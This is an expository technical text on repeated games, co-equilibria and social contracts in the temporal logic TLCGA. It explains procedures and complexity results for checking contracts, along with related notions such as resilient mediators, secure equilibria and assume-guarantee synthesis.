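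The lecture notes *Repeated Games* reach the same outcome for Nash equilibrium by reasoning backward from the last round. Both players defect in that round because no later round depends on what they do. Cooperating in the round before therefore can't win future cooperation, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The result changes if the game never ends and the players care about their long-run average payoff. This is the value that the average approaches as the number of rounds grows or, if the average never settles, the lowest level to which it keeps returning. Enqvist and Goranko's temporal operators don't express averages, but their definition of a co-equilibrium still applies, because each course of the game either meets the goal of "a long-run average of at least 1" or doesn't.

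Consider the strategy that *Repeated Games* calls "grim": cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever. Suppose Bill follows it and Rose first defects in round *t*. He gets 2 in each of the *t* − 1 rounds before that, 0 in round *t*, and at least 1 in every later round. After *T* rounds, his total is at least

> 2(*t* − 1) + 0 + (*T* − *t*) = *T* + *t* − 2,

so his average is at least 1 + (*t* − 2)/*T*. As *T* grows, the fraction shrinks towards 0, which leaves a long-run average of at least 1. If Rose never defects, he averages 2. Grim is therefore safe. Two players who both follow it cooperate forever and average 2 each, which achieves the societal goal of a total of 4. The pair of grim strategies is a co-equilibrium, so a contract that was impossible in one round, or in any fixed number of rounds, now exists.

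The worst case for Bill is that Rose defects at once. His average is then 0.9 after ten rounds and 0.999 after a thousand, and it approaches 1 without reaching it. This loss doesn't affect his long-run average, and neither would a million bad rounds at the start, so a player who needs points soon has a goal other than the long-run average.

*Repeated Games* represents such impatience with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, so that a payoff counts δ times as much as the same payoff one round earlier. The total is scaled so that a steady 2 per round is worth 2. If Rose defects from the first round on, grim is worth δ to Bill, or 0.9 when δ is 0.9. No other strategy that opens with cooperation can guarantee more, because he gets 0 in the first round and at most 1 in each later round. With discounting, the contract exists only if each player will accept a guarantee of δ instead of 1, losing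 1 − δ if the other player defects from the first round on.

### Punishment and self-defence

According to the folk theorem, as Fudenberg and Maskin (1991) state it in *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games*, any feasible and individually rational payoffs of a one-round game can be the average payoffs in a Nash equilibrium when the game repeats forever. Payoffs are feasible if the players can produce them by mixing the outcomes of single rounds. For example, Bill and Rose could average 1.5 each by taking turns giving up a cap for nothing.

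Payoffs are "individually rational" here if each player gets at least its *minmax value*, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who knows their actions and responds as well as possible. In the cap game this equals the security level, 1. In general it may be higher, because a player has to guarantee its security level without knowing what the others will do. For example, if nobody randomises, the second friend's security level is 0 because they have no safe action, but their minmax value is 1 because they could always match the first friend's choice if they knew it.

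*Proof of the Folk Theorem* gives a short argument for long-run average payoffs. The players agree on a cycle of outcomes whose averages match the target payoffs. If one of them deviates, all the others switch forever to the actions that hold the deviator to its minmax value. A player therefore can't raise its average above what the agreement gives it by deviating.

We can derive a counterpart for contracts by replacing punishment with self-defence. Each agent follows the agreed cycle until someone departs from it, then switches forever to an action that guarantees its own security level, so its long-run average can't fall below that level. Thus, if each agent's individual goal is to average at least its security level, any feasible payoffs that give everyone that much can serve as the societal goal. The agents must see each other's actions, since otherwise they wouldn't know when to switch.

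In the cap game, punishment and self-defence are the same action, because by defecting Bill both holds Rose to 1 and secures 1 for himself. With three players they can come apart. Grossi and Turrini, in *Dependence in Games and Dependence Games*, describe three jurors who all want a defendant found guilty, though each would rather leave the guilty votes to the other two. No juror wants to be alone in voting guilty. A juror's payoffs are:

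| Own vote | Both others vote guilty | One other does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| guilty | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| innocent | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The security level is 1, which a juror gets by voting innocent, and the minmax value is also 1. Suppose the jurors meet repeatedly and agree always to vote guilty, which gives them 3 each. In the proof in *Repeated Games*, players punish the first one who deviates *alone*. If two jurors vote innocent together in every round, neither has deviated alone, so the third keeps voting guilty and gets 0 forever. The plan is still a Nash equilibrium if the jurors are patient enough, because a Nash equilibrium only requires that no player gain by deviating alone. But it isn't a co-equilibrium for the goal of averaging at least 1. If payoffs are long-run averages, it becomes one when each juror switches to voting innocent after any deviation, whether by one juror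 or several.

The two results also depend on patience in different ways. *Repeated Games* proves that a pair of grim strategies is a Nash equilibrium in the cap game whenever δ is above ½, because the 1 point Rose gains by defecting is then worth less than the later points she loses. The equilibrium therefore depends on how Rose values the future, whereas Bill's guarantee of δ depends only on how he values it and holds even if Rose is too impatient for any punishment to deter her.

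The folk theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players will choose. Permanent mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium of the endless cap game, and *Repeated Games* describes the choice between it and permanent cooperation as a coordination problem. A social contract starts from a stated societal goal. If that goal is a total of 4, it rules out permanent defection, even though defection is safe for both players.

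### Conflicting goals and unwanted chores

Repetition can't help if the agents' goals are directly opposed. In the party example, the first friend wants to go and the third wants the first to stay away. If both had safe strategies and followed them, the first friend would both go and stay away, which is impossible. So at least one of them has no safe strategy, whatever the order of moves and however long the game lasts. The second friend, by contrast, would have a safe strategy if they could see what the first friend did before choosing, because they could copy it.

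In other games, every agent can protect itself, and the agents could also achieve the societal goal, but they can't do both at once. Suppose three programs share a server that one of them has to repair tonight. A program that spends the night on its own job is certain to finish it. The one that repairs the server will finish its job only if another program helps. The safe action for each is to do its own job, but if all three do so, the server isn't repaired. Two of them could stay safe if the third took the risk, but a co-equilibrium must protect all three.

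### Agents that need the shared system

Contracts face a more basic obstacle when an agent's own goal depends on the societal goal. Suppose agent *a* can't reach its goal φₐ unless the societal goal θ holds. A safe strategy secures φₐ whatever the others do, and φₐ never holds without θ, so the same strategy also secures θ whatever the others do. In symbols, if every course of the game that meets φₐ also meets θ, then

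> ⟨[*a* ▷ φₐ]⟩ → ⟨[*a* ▷ θ]⟩.

A contract can therefore exist only if every agent that depends on the societal goal in this way can achieve it alone, whatever the other agents do. Agents that could do without the shared system are easier to bring into a contract than agents that need it.

Some numbers show how sharp the effect can be. Agents A, B and C share a server that any one of them can crash, and the societal goal is to keep it running for the night. Each agent chooses one of three actions:

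| Action | Earnings if no other agent crashes the server | Earnings if another agent does |
|---|---|---|
| run a job on the server | 10 | 0 |
| run a job on its own machine | 4 | 4 |
| crash the server | 0 | 0 |

If all three run their jobs on the server, they earn 10 each and the server stays up. No agent could earn more, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Whether a contract exists depends on what each agent wants to be sure of:

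- **At least 4.** Running a job on its own machine is safe for each agent. If all three do this, the server stays up, so a contract exists. They earn 12 in total, instead of the 30 they could have earned on the server.
- **At least 5.** Only a job on the server earns that much, and only if nobody crashes it. Each agent would have to be able to keep the server up alone, and none can, so no contract exists.

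A single dependent agent can prevent a contract. Suppose A and B want at least 4 and C wants only 1, but C's own machine has broken down. C now needs the server to earn anything, so it has no safe action. No plan is a co-equilibrium for all three, although A and B are as safe as before.

Repetition helps up to a point. If the server restarts every morning and C's machine works again, each agent can use the server until the first crash and its own machine from then on. Each agent then earns 10 a night while the server stays up and is guaranteed a long-run average of at least 4. But a guaranteed average of 5 is still impossible, because the others could crash the server every night.

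No agent in this example has a reason to crash the server, since an agent that crashes it earns nothing. But a co-equilibrium must also hold against faults and intruders. Enqvist and Goranko call the co-equilibrium an ideal that is often impossible in practice, and go on to consider weaker kinds of stability.

Grossi and Turrini treat dependence much more favourably, as the basis for agreement. They say that one player depends on another for an outcome if the other's action in that outcome is the best one for the first player. When Bill and Rose exchange caps, each does what is best for the other, so each depends on the other and they have something to trade. On this account, an agreement lets players swap control of their actions. They give the example of two horsemen who race for a prize that will go to the owner of the *slower* horse. Both dawdle, and the race drags on until a passer-by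 suggests that they swap horses. Each then rides the other's horse as fast as possible.

The same swap would make the cap exchange safe. Suppose Bill decides whether Rose's cap changes hands, and Rose decides about Bill's. By taking her cap, Bill gets 2 if she takes his and 3 if she doesn't, so his security level rises from 1 to 2. Rose's rises in the same way. Even if each player now insists on at least 2, the one-round test finds a contract in which each takes the other's cap and the total is 4. The four outcomes have the same payoffs as before, but the players no longer have to trust each other to hand anything over.

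## How can a computer check or construct one?

The cap exchange has only four outcomes, so we can check by hand whether it has a contract. A game that never ends usually has infinitely many strategies, even with a handful of states, so a computer can't check them all. But for many goals, we only need to know the states from which each agent can still secure its own goal. If the game has finitely many states, a computer can find these.

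### A procedure in four steps

The following procedure comes directly from the definition of a co-equilibrium. It covers two kinds of individual goal. The first is an "always" goal G χ, such as "the aisle never jams". The second depends only on the long run, such as "return to the charger again and again" or "average at least 4 a night in the long run", so no finite beginning can determine whether it is met.

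1. For each agent, compute its *safe states*, from which it has a strategy that secures its goal whatever the others do. If the starting state isn't safe for every agent, no contract exists.
2. An action *keeps an agent safe* if it leads to one of that agent's safe states whatever the others do. Keep only the joint moves in which every agent's own action keeps it safe.
3. Search the remaining moves for an endless path from the start that meets the societal goal and every individual goal. If there is none, no contract exists.
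4. Otherwise, let each agent follow the path. If the game ever leaves it, each agent switches to a strategy that secures its own goal from there.

For the goal G χ, step 1 starts with all the states where χ holds. It then repeatedly removes every state where each of the agent's actions could lead outside the set, until no such state remains. Every pass but the last removes at least one state, so the computation must end.

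In the four-state password game, Alice's goal is that Bob never has access without her. Step 1 therefore begins with "neither", "only Alice" and "both". All three stay in the set because Alice can withhold her password in "neither", and in the other two she has access and cannot lose it. Bob's safe states are "neither", "only Bob" and "both".

To include an escrow without adding states, suppose that it returns any unmatched deposit at the end of the round. At "neither", Alice then has these actions:

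| Alice's action | Possible next states | Keeps Alice safe? |
|---|---|---|
| withhold | neither, only Alice | yes |
| send directly | only Bob, both | no |
| deposit with the escrow | neither, only Alice, both | yes |

Without the escrow, the players have only the first two actions, and step 2 leaves each with "withhold". The only remaining path stays at "neither" forever, so step 3 fails and there is no contract. With the escrow, the players can also deposit. If both do, they reach "both", which meets the societal goal, and step 4 turns the path into a contract in which each player deposits in the first round and, if the exchange doesn't happen, withholds from then on.

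### Why the procedure is correct

Suppose Alice follows the plan and the game leaves the path. Her last action kept her safe, so she has a strategy that secures her goal from the new state. If her goal is G χ, then χ has held at every state so far, because it holds at all her safe states, and this strategy makes it hold from now on. If her goal depends only on the long run, the states visited so far don't affect whether she meets it. If the game never leaves the path, she meets her goal because step 3 chose a path that meets it.

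The procedure also finds a contract whenever one exists. If everyone follows a co-equilibrium, then at each point on the resulting course, the rest of Alice's strategy still secures her goal, so the current state is safe for her. Whatever the others do in the next round, the state that follows is also safe for her, so her action keeps her safe. Since this holds for every agent, step 2 keeps the whole course, and step 3 has at least one path to find.

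Under the resulting plan, if a network fault delays Bob's deposit by one round, Alice gives up on the exchange for good, although she could deposit again at no risk. Agents with "always" goals can return to a plan as often as they like, provided that they only use actions that keep them safe. Agents with long-run goals must be more careful. In the example of three agents that share a server, an agent that went back to the server after every crash could earn nothing night after night, so it can go back only a fixed number of times.

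### Goals that need meeting only once

For goals that require something to happen eventually, step 1 works in the opposite direction. It begins with the states where the agent has succeeded and adds every state from which the agent has an action that leads into the set, whatever the others do.

In the narrow aisle, Red's set begins with the states where Red is through. Step 1 adds "Blue is through", because Red then only needs to go. It can't add the start, because going from there may cause a jam and waiting may change nothing. The start is therefore not safe for Red, so the procedure stops and reports that no contract exists.

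Here the other steps need no change either, because a robot that is through stays through, so Red's goal amounts to being through from some point on, which depends only on the long run. A goal such as "visit the depot once" is different if the robot can leave the depot again. After its visit, the robot may go somewhere from which it can never return to the depot, and its goal remains met, but step 2 would wrongly exclude that move.

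The remedy is to record in the state whether the robot has already made its visit. Each such goal can double the number of states, so ten robots with one such goal each could multiply the number of states by 1,024.

### What agents must remember

To carry out step 4, an agent must remember how far along the path it is and whether the game has left the path. For goals written with temporal operators, the path can be a finite beginning followed by a loop, so finite memory is enough.

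An agent may need some memory even when each goal is simple, as with the agent that has to visit the places on both sides of a junction. Enqvist and Goranko show that the same problem arises when the agent has one of these goals for itself and shares the other with a companion.

### What agents must see

The three-player game in which player 1 shares a goal with each of the others requires a different kind of knowledge. *The Temporal Logic of Coalitional Goal Assignments in Concurrent Multiplayer Games* (2022), the journal version of Enqvist and Goranko's paper, sets out the game's moves in full. Players 1 and 2 want *p* to hold always, and players 1 and 3 want *q* to hold always. If all three follow the plan, the game goes to a state where both hold forever. If player 2 or player 3 deviates, it goes to a fork, where player 1 must choose between a state with only *p* and a state with only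 *q*.

The right choice depends on who deviated, which player 1 can't tell from the fork itself. Enqvist and Goranko also show how to put this information into the states by splitting the fork into copies according to the actions that led there. This construction enlarges a game at most quadratically.

In a co-equilibrium only single agents and the whole society have goals, and then it is enough to observe states. To see why, suppose Alice has a strategy that depends on the others' actions as well as on the states. She can replace the actions she doesn't see with a guess:

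- As long as the states match the plan, she guesses that everyone is following it.
- If a state doesn't match, she picks some actions by the others that would have led there, given her own action, and sticks to that guess about the past.
- In each round she does what her original strategy prescribes for the history she has guessed.

Her guess at the history may be wrong, but its states are always correct, and it could have occurred while she followed her original strategy. That strategy achieves her goal in every such history. Since her goal depends only on the states, she also achieves it in the actual history. If everyone follows the plan, every guess is correct and they achieve the societal goal.

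Player 1 can't do this at the fork. Its guarantee to each of players 2 and 3 covers only histories in which that player complied, so no single guess satisfies both guarantees. For rival firms in a warehouse, a record of where the robots were is therefore enough to run a co-equilibrium, but alliances with goals of their own may also need a record of what each robot did.

### The logic TLCGA

Enqvist and Goranko's logic is called the "temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments" (TLCGA). Its central operator is ⟨[γ]⟩, which is true at a state if a single strategy profile guarantees each group the goal that γ assigns it, whatever everyone outside the group does. Each goal has the form X φ, G φ or φ U ψ, and F φ is a special case of the last.

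The statements φ and ψ may themselves contain the operator. For example, ⟨[Agt ▷ G ⟨[γ]⟩]⟩ means that the agents together can stay forever in states where the goals in γ remain achievable. If only one group has a goal, the operator expresses what that group can guarantee against everyone else, as in alternating-time temporal logic.

TLCGA and the four-step procedure partly overlap. TLCGA allows goals for any group, but no single goal in it can express "again and again" or a long-run average. The extension TLCGA⁺ lets a group have several temporal goals at once.

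Enqvist and Goranko's main technical device is to *unfold* a long-term goal into a condition on the present and a condition on the next state. For a single group *C*, "always χ" unfolds like this:

> ⟨[C ▷ G χ]⟩ ↔ χ ∧ ⟨[C ▷ X ⟨[C ▷ G χ]⟩]⟩

The group can keep χ true forever if χ is true now and the group can make sure that, in the next state, it can still keep χ true forever.

With several groups, a deviation changes which goals remain under protection, and the unfolding has to reflect this. Let K be the formula for the password contract, S_A the statement that Alice can protect herself from now on, and S_B the same for Bob. Using ∨ for "or", we can write the unfolding of K as:

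> K ↔ (H_A ∧ H_B ∧ S_A ∧ S_B) ∨ ((H_A ↔ H_B) ∧ ⟨[{A, B} ▷ X K; A ▷ X S_A; B ▷ X S_B]⟩)

The first alternative is that Alice and Bob both already have access and can protect themselves from now on. The second is that neither has an unfair advantage now and they have a joint move that meets two conditions. If both make the move, a contract must still exist in the next state. Each agent's part of the move must also keep that agent safe whatever the other does. This is the same test as in step 2.

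### Least and greatest fixed points

The unfolding is an equation with K on both sides, so it does not yet give a method for finding the states where K is true. A set of states that solves such an equation is called a *fixed point*, and there may be more than one.

Without an escrow, the password equation has at least two solutions. One contains only "both". The other also contains "neither", because Alice and Bob can withhold and stay at "neither", which is itself in the set. The second solution is wrong because it counts putting off the exchange forever as completing it.

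Enqvist and Goranko prove that the correct solution is the smallest one, the *least fixed point*, whenever at least one long-term goal is an "until" or "eventually" goal. To compute it, we start with no states and add those that qualify. In the password game, "both" qualifies first. "Neither" then qualifies only if a joint move leads from it to "both" while keeping each player safe, which requires an escrow.

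If all the long-term goals are "always" goals, the correct solution is the *greatest fixed point*. We compute it by starting with all the states and removing those that fail. The least solution is useless because it is the empty set.

### Proving statements about contracts

A designer may also want to reason about contracts in general, without a particular game in mind. Enqvist and Goranko give a system of axioms and rules for this. Besides Merge, which combines the strategies of groups with no common members, it contains:

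| Axiom or rule | What it says |
|---|---|
| Triv | Agents can always achieve trivial goals. |
| Safe | Even all the agents together can't bring about a contradiction. |
| GrandCoalition | If everyone follows a plan, there is one next state, in which any statement is either true or false. |
| Case | Either a group's part of the plan guarantees a statement in the next state, or some response by the outsiders makes it false. |
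| Con | A group can count on whatever its subgroups guarantee for the next state. |
| Goal monotonicity | If φ implies ψ, a group that can secure φ in the next state can also secure ψ. |
| Fix | A goal assignment is equivalent to its unfolding. |
| Induction and co-induction | These rules pick out the least or the greatest solution of the unfolding. |

This system is sound and complete when combined with *modus ponens*, the rule for inferring ψ from φ and "if φ then ψ". It proves exactly the TLCGA formulas that are true in all games of this kind.

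To prove completeness, Enqvist and Goranko show how to build a game for any formula that the axioms don't contradict. Each agent's action in a round includes a vote for a goal assignment, a number, and a rule for settling whatever the votes leave open. A group secures its goal if all its members vote for it. The sum of the numbers selects the agent whose rule is used. Any agent outside the group can choose its number so that it is selected, so the group can't force more than its votes allow.

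They then join such rounds into a growing tree. An "eventually" goal that nothing in the tree has yet fulfilled is a defect, which they repair by extending the tree. Each extension may create new defects, which the next one repairs, and the infinite tree in the limit has none.

A separate argument shows that every formula with a model has a finite model. TLCGA is therefore decidable, which means a computer can always determine whether a formula is true in all games. It can search in parallel for a proof and a finite counterexample, one of which must exist.

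### How much computing this takes

*Model checking* tests whether a formula is true in a given game, for example whether a contract exists in this warehouse. *Satisfiability* is the problem of deciding whether the formula is true in at least one game. Solving it tells a designer whether a list of requirements, such as "a contract exists, but no single agent can crash the server", is compatible.

For model checking, Enqvist and Goranko translate their operator into Strategy Logic, a language with variables for strategies. The translation says that there are strategies *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ such that, for all strategies *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ and every group *C*, the goal γ(*C*) holds if members of *C* use their *x* and everyone else uses their *y*. Known results about Strategy Logic then give the two bounds for model checking below. The bound for satisfiability comes from a different translation, into a language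 that can express fixed points directly:

| Problem | Proved bound on the work |
|---|---|
| model checking, as the game grows | polynomial time |
| model checking, as the formula grows | at most doubly exponential time |
| satisfiability, with a fixed set of agents | at most triply exponential time |

A doubly exponential bound such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ increases from about 4 billion to about 18 billion billion when *n* goes from 5 to 6. But the bound is an upper limit, and exactly how hard model checking becomes as formulas grow is an open question.

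Enqvist and Goranko's paper gives two different bounds for deciding whether a TLCGA formula is satisfiable, doubly exponential time in the introduction and triply exponential time in the theorem in Section 9. The theorem's bound is the one to rely on, because the doubly exponential bound applies to the fixed-point language, and translating a TLCGA formula into that language can make it exponentially longer. In the slides for his 2024 lecture, Goranko gives a better bound, exponential space, and conjectures that exponential time is enough, but the slides don't include a proof of either.

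Statements about co-equilibria can be much easier to check. Enqvist and Goranko show that polynomial space is enough for formulas that don't nest the operator, if strategies depend only on states. Such strategies are enough for a co-equilibrium, so this bound covers any combination of un-nested statements about co-equilibria.

Model checking takes time polynomial in the size of the game, but that size includes the table of joint moves. Ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 joint moves at every state, and twenty have about 3.5 billion. The method is therefore practical only for a few agents, or for systems in which most agents have no choice at most moments.

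### Checking what rational agents will do

Rational verification instead assumes that agents will play an equilibrium. It can check whether a property holds in *some* Nash equilibrium or in *every* one. In the lift game, the lift keeps working in the two equilibria in which one robot boards, but it breaks in the equilibrium in which both do. The property "the lift keeps working" therefore holds in some equilibrium but not in every one. The lift game has no co-equilibrium, so the four-step procedure would end at step 1.

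For goals that depend only on the long run, we can search for a Nash equilibrium much as in the four-step procedure, but with the roles reversed. We first choose which agents will win. For each loser, we then compute the states from which *all the others together* can stop it from winning. Finally, we look for a path on which the chosen agents win and no loser can leave the states computed for it by deviating alone.

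This search is harder because we may have to try every possible set of winners, and because the other agents may have to observe actions to know whom to stop, even though every goal belongs to a single agent. In a co-equilibrium, by contrast, an agent that sees the game leave the path can protect itself without finding out who was responsible.

*Rational synthesis* constructs a strategy for one agent, often the system under design, that secures a property if the others respond rationally. Such a strategy may be less cautious than a safe one, and so may exist where no safe one does. But a strategy that leaves the others without any rational response passes the test automatically, which Brice calls "the temptation of chaos". For example, if a rational response means a subgame-perfect equilibrium, there may be none when payoffs are long-run averages. Brice therefore proposes testing a strategy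 against responses that are as rational as possible, meaning those in which agents could gain the least by deviating.

Enqvist and Goranko suggest that TLCGA could offer another way to formalize both rational verification and rational synthesis, but leave this to future work.

### Welfare and chance

A designer usually wants a good equilibrium, not just any equilibrium. Brice's constrained existence problem lets the designer demand a minimum payoff for every player. The difficulty depends heavily on what the players care about:

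| What players care about | Kind of equilibrium | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| long-run average | subgame-perfect | NP-complete |
| discounted total | Nash or subgame-perfect | not known to be decidable |
| keeping a resource, such as battery charge, from running out | Nash or subgame-perfect | undecidable |
| expected payoff in games with chance | Nash or subgame-perfect | undecidable |

"NP-complete" means a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, although no known method finds one quickly in every case. "Undecidable" means no program can answer the question correctly for all games, but a program can still give partial answers. In the resource games, it can eventually confirm that a suitable Nash equilibrium exists, but it may run forever if there is none. With discounted totals, it can eventually confirm that there is none, but it may run forever if there is one.

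It can be easier to find high welfare when we search only among contracts. If all individual goals are "always" goals, every path left after step 2 protects every agent. We can then look for the loop with the highest average total payoff, which is a standard problem that can be solved in polynomial time.

For the three agents that share a server, the result depends on the kind of goal. If each insists on earning at least 4 *every* night, only a job on its own machine guarantees that, and the best total is 12. If each wants a *long-run average* of at least 4, one bad night doesn't affect the average, so step 2 excludes nothing. Step 3 can then choose the path on which all three use the server every night and earn 30 in total.

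Chance causes trouble for both approaches. We can represent it in TLCGA as an extra agent, "nature", but a safe strategy must then succeed whatever nature does, so a strategy that relies on a lift that works 99.9 per cent of the time isn't safe. If we assign the societal goal to *all* the agents, that includes nature, and a plan may depend on good luck. We should instead assign the goal to all the agents except nature. Step 3 then has to find a joint strategy that works whatever nature does, rather than a single path.

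For equilibria, Brice finds that the problem becomes decidable again if every player is either extremely averse to risk or extremely drawn to it. The problem is NP-complete in that case, and solvable in polynomial time if all players are extremely drawn to risk.

### Existing tools

*Game-Theoretic Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (Najib, 2024) covers EVE, a rational verification tool for games between program modules whose goals are temporal formulas. It looks for Nash equilibria, so a positive answer doesn't mean that an agent is safe if the others deviate.

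The translation of co-equilibria into Strategy Logic makes it possible to use existing tools for that language. Step 1 alone needs only a model checker for alternating-time temporal logic, because it determines what a single agent can guarantee. Enqvist and Goranko list practically efficient algorithms for TLCGA itself as future work.

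## What can be promised when agents cannot protect themselves alone?

The three agents that share a server have no contract if each wants to earn at least 5, even though each would earn 10 if all three used it and nobody crashed it. Researchers have proposed several weaker guarantees for plans like this one. Each guarantee depends on an assumption about the agents that might break the plan, such as how many there are or what they want.

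Whether a guarantee holds depends on what a deviator can do and what this costs it, so it helps to have three versions of the server:

| Version | What deviators can do | What they then earn |
|---|---|---|
| Shared crash | Any agent can crash the server. | 0 |
| Saved job | Any agent can save its own finished job and then crash the server. | 10, if no other agent crashes it |
| Vote | Nobody can crash the server, but any two agents can delete the third's job. | 10 each |

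The shared crash is the original example. In every version, an agent whose job is lost earns 0, and a job on an agent's own machine earns 4. An agent *wins* if it earns at least 5 and *loses* otherwise. The plan is for all three agents to run their jobs on the server and leave each other alone. This plan is not a co-equilibrium in any version, because two agents that deviate can always make the third lose.

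### A limited number of deviators

One option is to promise *t*-immunity, which protects followers against up to *t* deviators instead of all the other agents at once. In the vote version, a single vote has no effect, so the plan is 1-immune. The plan is not 2-immune, because two votes are enough to delete a job. The other two versions aren't even 1-immune.

A co-equilibrium is the extreme case, where *t* = *n* − 1 for *n* agents and every goal is met when all follow the plan. Each time *t* falls by one, a follower must rely on one more agent. In the vote version, A needs at least one of B and C to keep to the plan, but doesn't need to know which.

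Immunity assumes nothing about what the deviators want. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, argues that large systems nearly always have some users who don't respond to incentives as expected. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, almost 70 per cent of users shared no files, as expected of self-interested users. But some did share, and the top 1 per cent of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. Other users may behave unexpectedly because their computer is faulty or they don't understand the software.

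A plan is *k*-resilient if no group of up to *k* agents can deviate in a way that benefits all its members. A 1-resilient plan is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose deleting a job in the vote version frees capacity, so the two remaining agents earn 12 each instead of 10. No agent can gain alone, but B and C can gain by deleting A's job together, so the plan is 1-resilient but not 2-resilient.

If deleting A's job frees no capacity, B and C still earn 10 and the plan is 2-resilient. But they also lose nothing by deleting it, so resilience doesn't protect A from careless or spiteful partners.

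A *(k, t)-robust* plan combines the two guarantees. It is *t*-immune, and no group of up to *k* agents can gain by deviating, even if up to *t* others deviate arbitrarily. A stronger form of resilience rules out deviations that benefit even one member of the group. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) motivates this form with the case of an agent that controls the rest of its group, for example by hijacking computers on a network.

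### Replacing a trusted mediator

Some plans need a *mediator*, a trusted party that receives private messages from the agents and advises each on what to do. For example, the three agents could tell a mediator how urgent their jobs are, and it could give each a time slot without revealing the others' answers. Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern showed in 2006 that agents can often achieve the same result by exchanging messages with each other instead. The 2007 paper adds matching limits on when this is possible.

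The number of agents needed depends on *k*, *t* and the tools available:

| Number of agents | What else they need | Result | Fewest agents if *k* = *t* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than 3*k* + 3*t* | nothing | exact | 7 |
| more than 2*k* + 3*t* | known payoffs and a punishment | exact | 6 |
| more than 2*k* + 2*t* | a way to broadcast to everyone | approximate | 5 |
| more than *k* + 3*t* | cryptography | approximate | 5 |
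| more than *k* + *t* | cryptography and a public-key infrastructure | approximate | 3 |

"Approximate" means that deviators may gain, but by no more than an amount the designers can make as small as they like. The punishment is a strategy that leaves every agent worse off than under the plan, even if up to *k* + *t* agents don't join in. A public-key infrastructure certifies which cryptographic key belongs to whom.

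The first four thresholds are tight in the sense that, with fewer agents and only the listed tools, some games have a mediated plan that conversation can't reproduce, though conversation may still suffice in other games. Several of these limits come from the problem of Byzantine agreement, in which honest agents must reach a common decision even though some participants may lie. Without tools such as signatures, they can do this only if fewer than a third of the participants are faulty.

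Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results replace trust in the mediator with trust in something else, such as the public-key infrastructure. They think groups on the internet may still prefer this, because alliances change too quickly for each group to find and hire a mediator it trusts.

Agents can replace the mediator with conversation only if the mediated plan is already (*k*, *t*)-robust. Exchanging messages cannot make the plan for the shared-crash server 1-immune, because an agent can crash that server alone.

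### Deviators that put their own goals first

If we assume that the other agents care about their own goals, a plan may only need to ensure that no agent can harm another without harming itself. A *secure equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium that also meets this condition.

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński introduced the secure equilibrium in *Games with Secure Equilibria* for systems built from several components, each with its own specification. They assume each player first maximizes its own payoff and then, among options equally good for itself, picks the one worst for the other player. A secure equilibrium holds even among agents as hostile as their own interests allow. A collectively minded agent is a much friendlier partner, because it settles ties in favour of the societal goal.

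The plan for the shared-crash server is secure because an agent that crashes the server loses its own job too. The plan is not secure in the saved-job version, where a deviator can ruin the other two agents and still earn 10. It is secure in the vote version because the definition covers only agents that deviate alone.

This hostility can prevent cooperation that would benefit everyone. In a game from *Games with Secure Equilibria*, which we can retell with robots, Red decides whether to open a gate for Blue. If Red opens it, Blue can turn left or right:

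| Choices | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Red opens, Blue turns left | wins | wins |
| Red opens, Blue turns right | loses | wins |
| Red keeps the gate shut | loses | loses |

The plan in which both robots win isn't secure, because Blue could turn right and still win while Red loses. If Blue plans to turn right, Red loses anyway, so it can shut the gate without doing any worse. The only secure equilibrium is therefore for the gate to stay shut and both robots to lose.

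Chatterjee and colleagues' main result is that every two-player game of this kind, in which the players move in turn and either win or lose, has exactly one best secure outcome. From every state, either one player can win while making the other lose, or each has a *retaliating* strategy, which guarantees that they win if the other player does. In the second case, the best secure outcome is a win for both players if some pair of retaliating strategies can lead to one, and a loss for both otherwise.

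With more than two players, we have to choose between two definitions of secure equilibrium. *Existence of Secure Equilibrium in Multi-Player Games with Perfect Information* (2014) gives a game in which only player 1 has a choice. One action gives the three players payoffs of 1, 2 and 0, and the other gives them 1, 0 and 2. Whichever action the plan prescribes, player 1 can harm another player by switching, without lowering its own payoff. If secure means that no player can do this, the game has no secure equilibrium. A weaker definition counts only deviations that harm someone and help no other player. Both actions are then secure, because switching helps one player while harming another. The two definitions give the same result for the shared server, because an agent that saves its job and then crashes the server harms both of the others.

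*Complexity of the Existence of Constrained Secure Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* (Mizuno, Takata and Seki, 2025) uses the weaker definition and shows that, for a broad class of long-run goals, polynomial space is enough to decide whether a secure equilibrium with a given set of winners exists. In the paper's example, all three players win by cycling through three states. If player 2 sends the game back to player 1, player 1 ends the cycle by moving to a state where only player 3 wins. This threat deters player 2, but if player 2 deviates anyway, player 1 also loses, despite following the plan.

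### Programs that rely on each other's specifications

*Assume-guarantee synthesis* applies the same idea to constructing programs. Chatterjee and Henzinger, in *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis*, look for two programs that meet three conditions, where Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the programs' goals:

- Program 1 guarantees Φ₂ → Φ₁, whatever program 2 does.
- Program 2 guarantees Φ₁ → Φ₂, whatever program 1 does.
- If both run as designed, they achieve both goals.

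Each program therefore meets its own goal if the other meets its goal. The conditions must hold no matter how a scheduler divides time between the programs, as long as both keep getting turns.

Their example is mutual exclusion. Two programs share a resource that only one may use at a time, and each must eventually get access whenever it asks. Each program's goal includes both requirements, so both goals fail if the programs ever use the resource at the same time.

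If two programs sharing a resource only have to succeed together, a poor design can meet the requirement. In one such design, each program waits until the other hands over the turn. This works while both keep asking for the resource, but if one stops asking, the other waits forever. Requiring each program to meet its goal alone, as a co-equilibrium does, makes the problem unsolvable, because a program that asks for the resource must eventually use it, and a badly written partner can use it at the same time.

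Assume-guarantee synthesis avoids both problems, and its algorithm produces Peterson's protocol, a well-known solution. A program that needs the resource raises a flag and gives the other program the turn. It then waits only while the other's flag is up and it is still the other's turn. If one program stops requesting the resource, its flag stays down and the other can proceed. A program that takes the resource out of turn can still prevent the other from meeting its goal, but it then also fails to meet its own.

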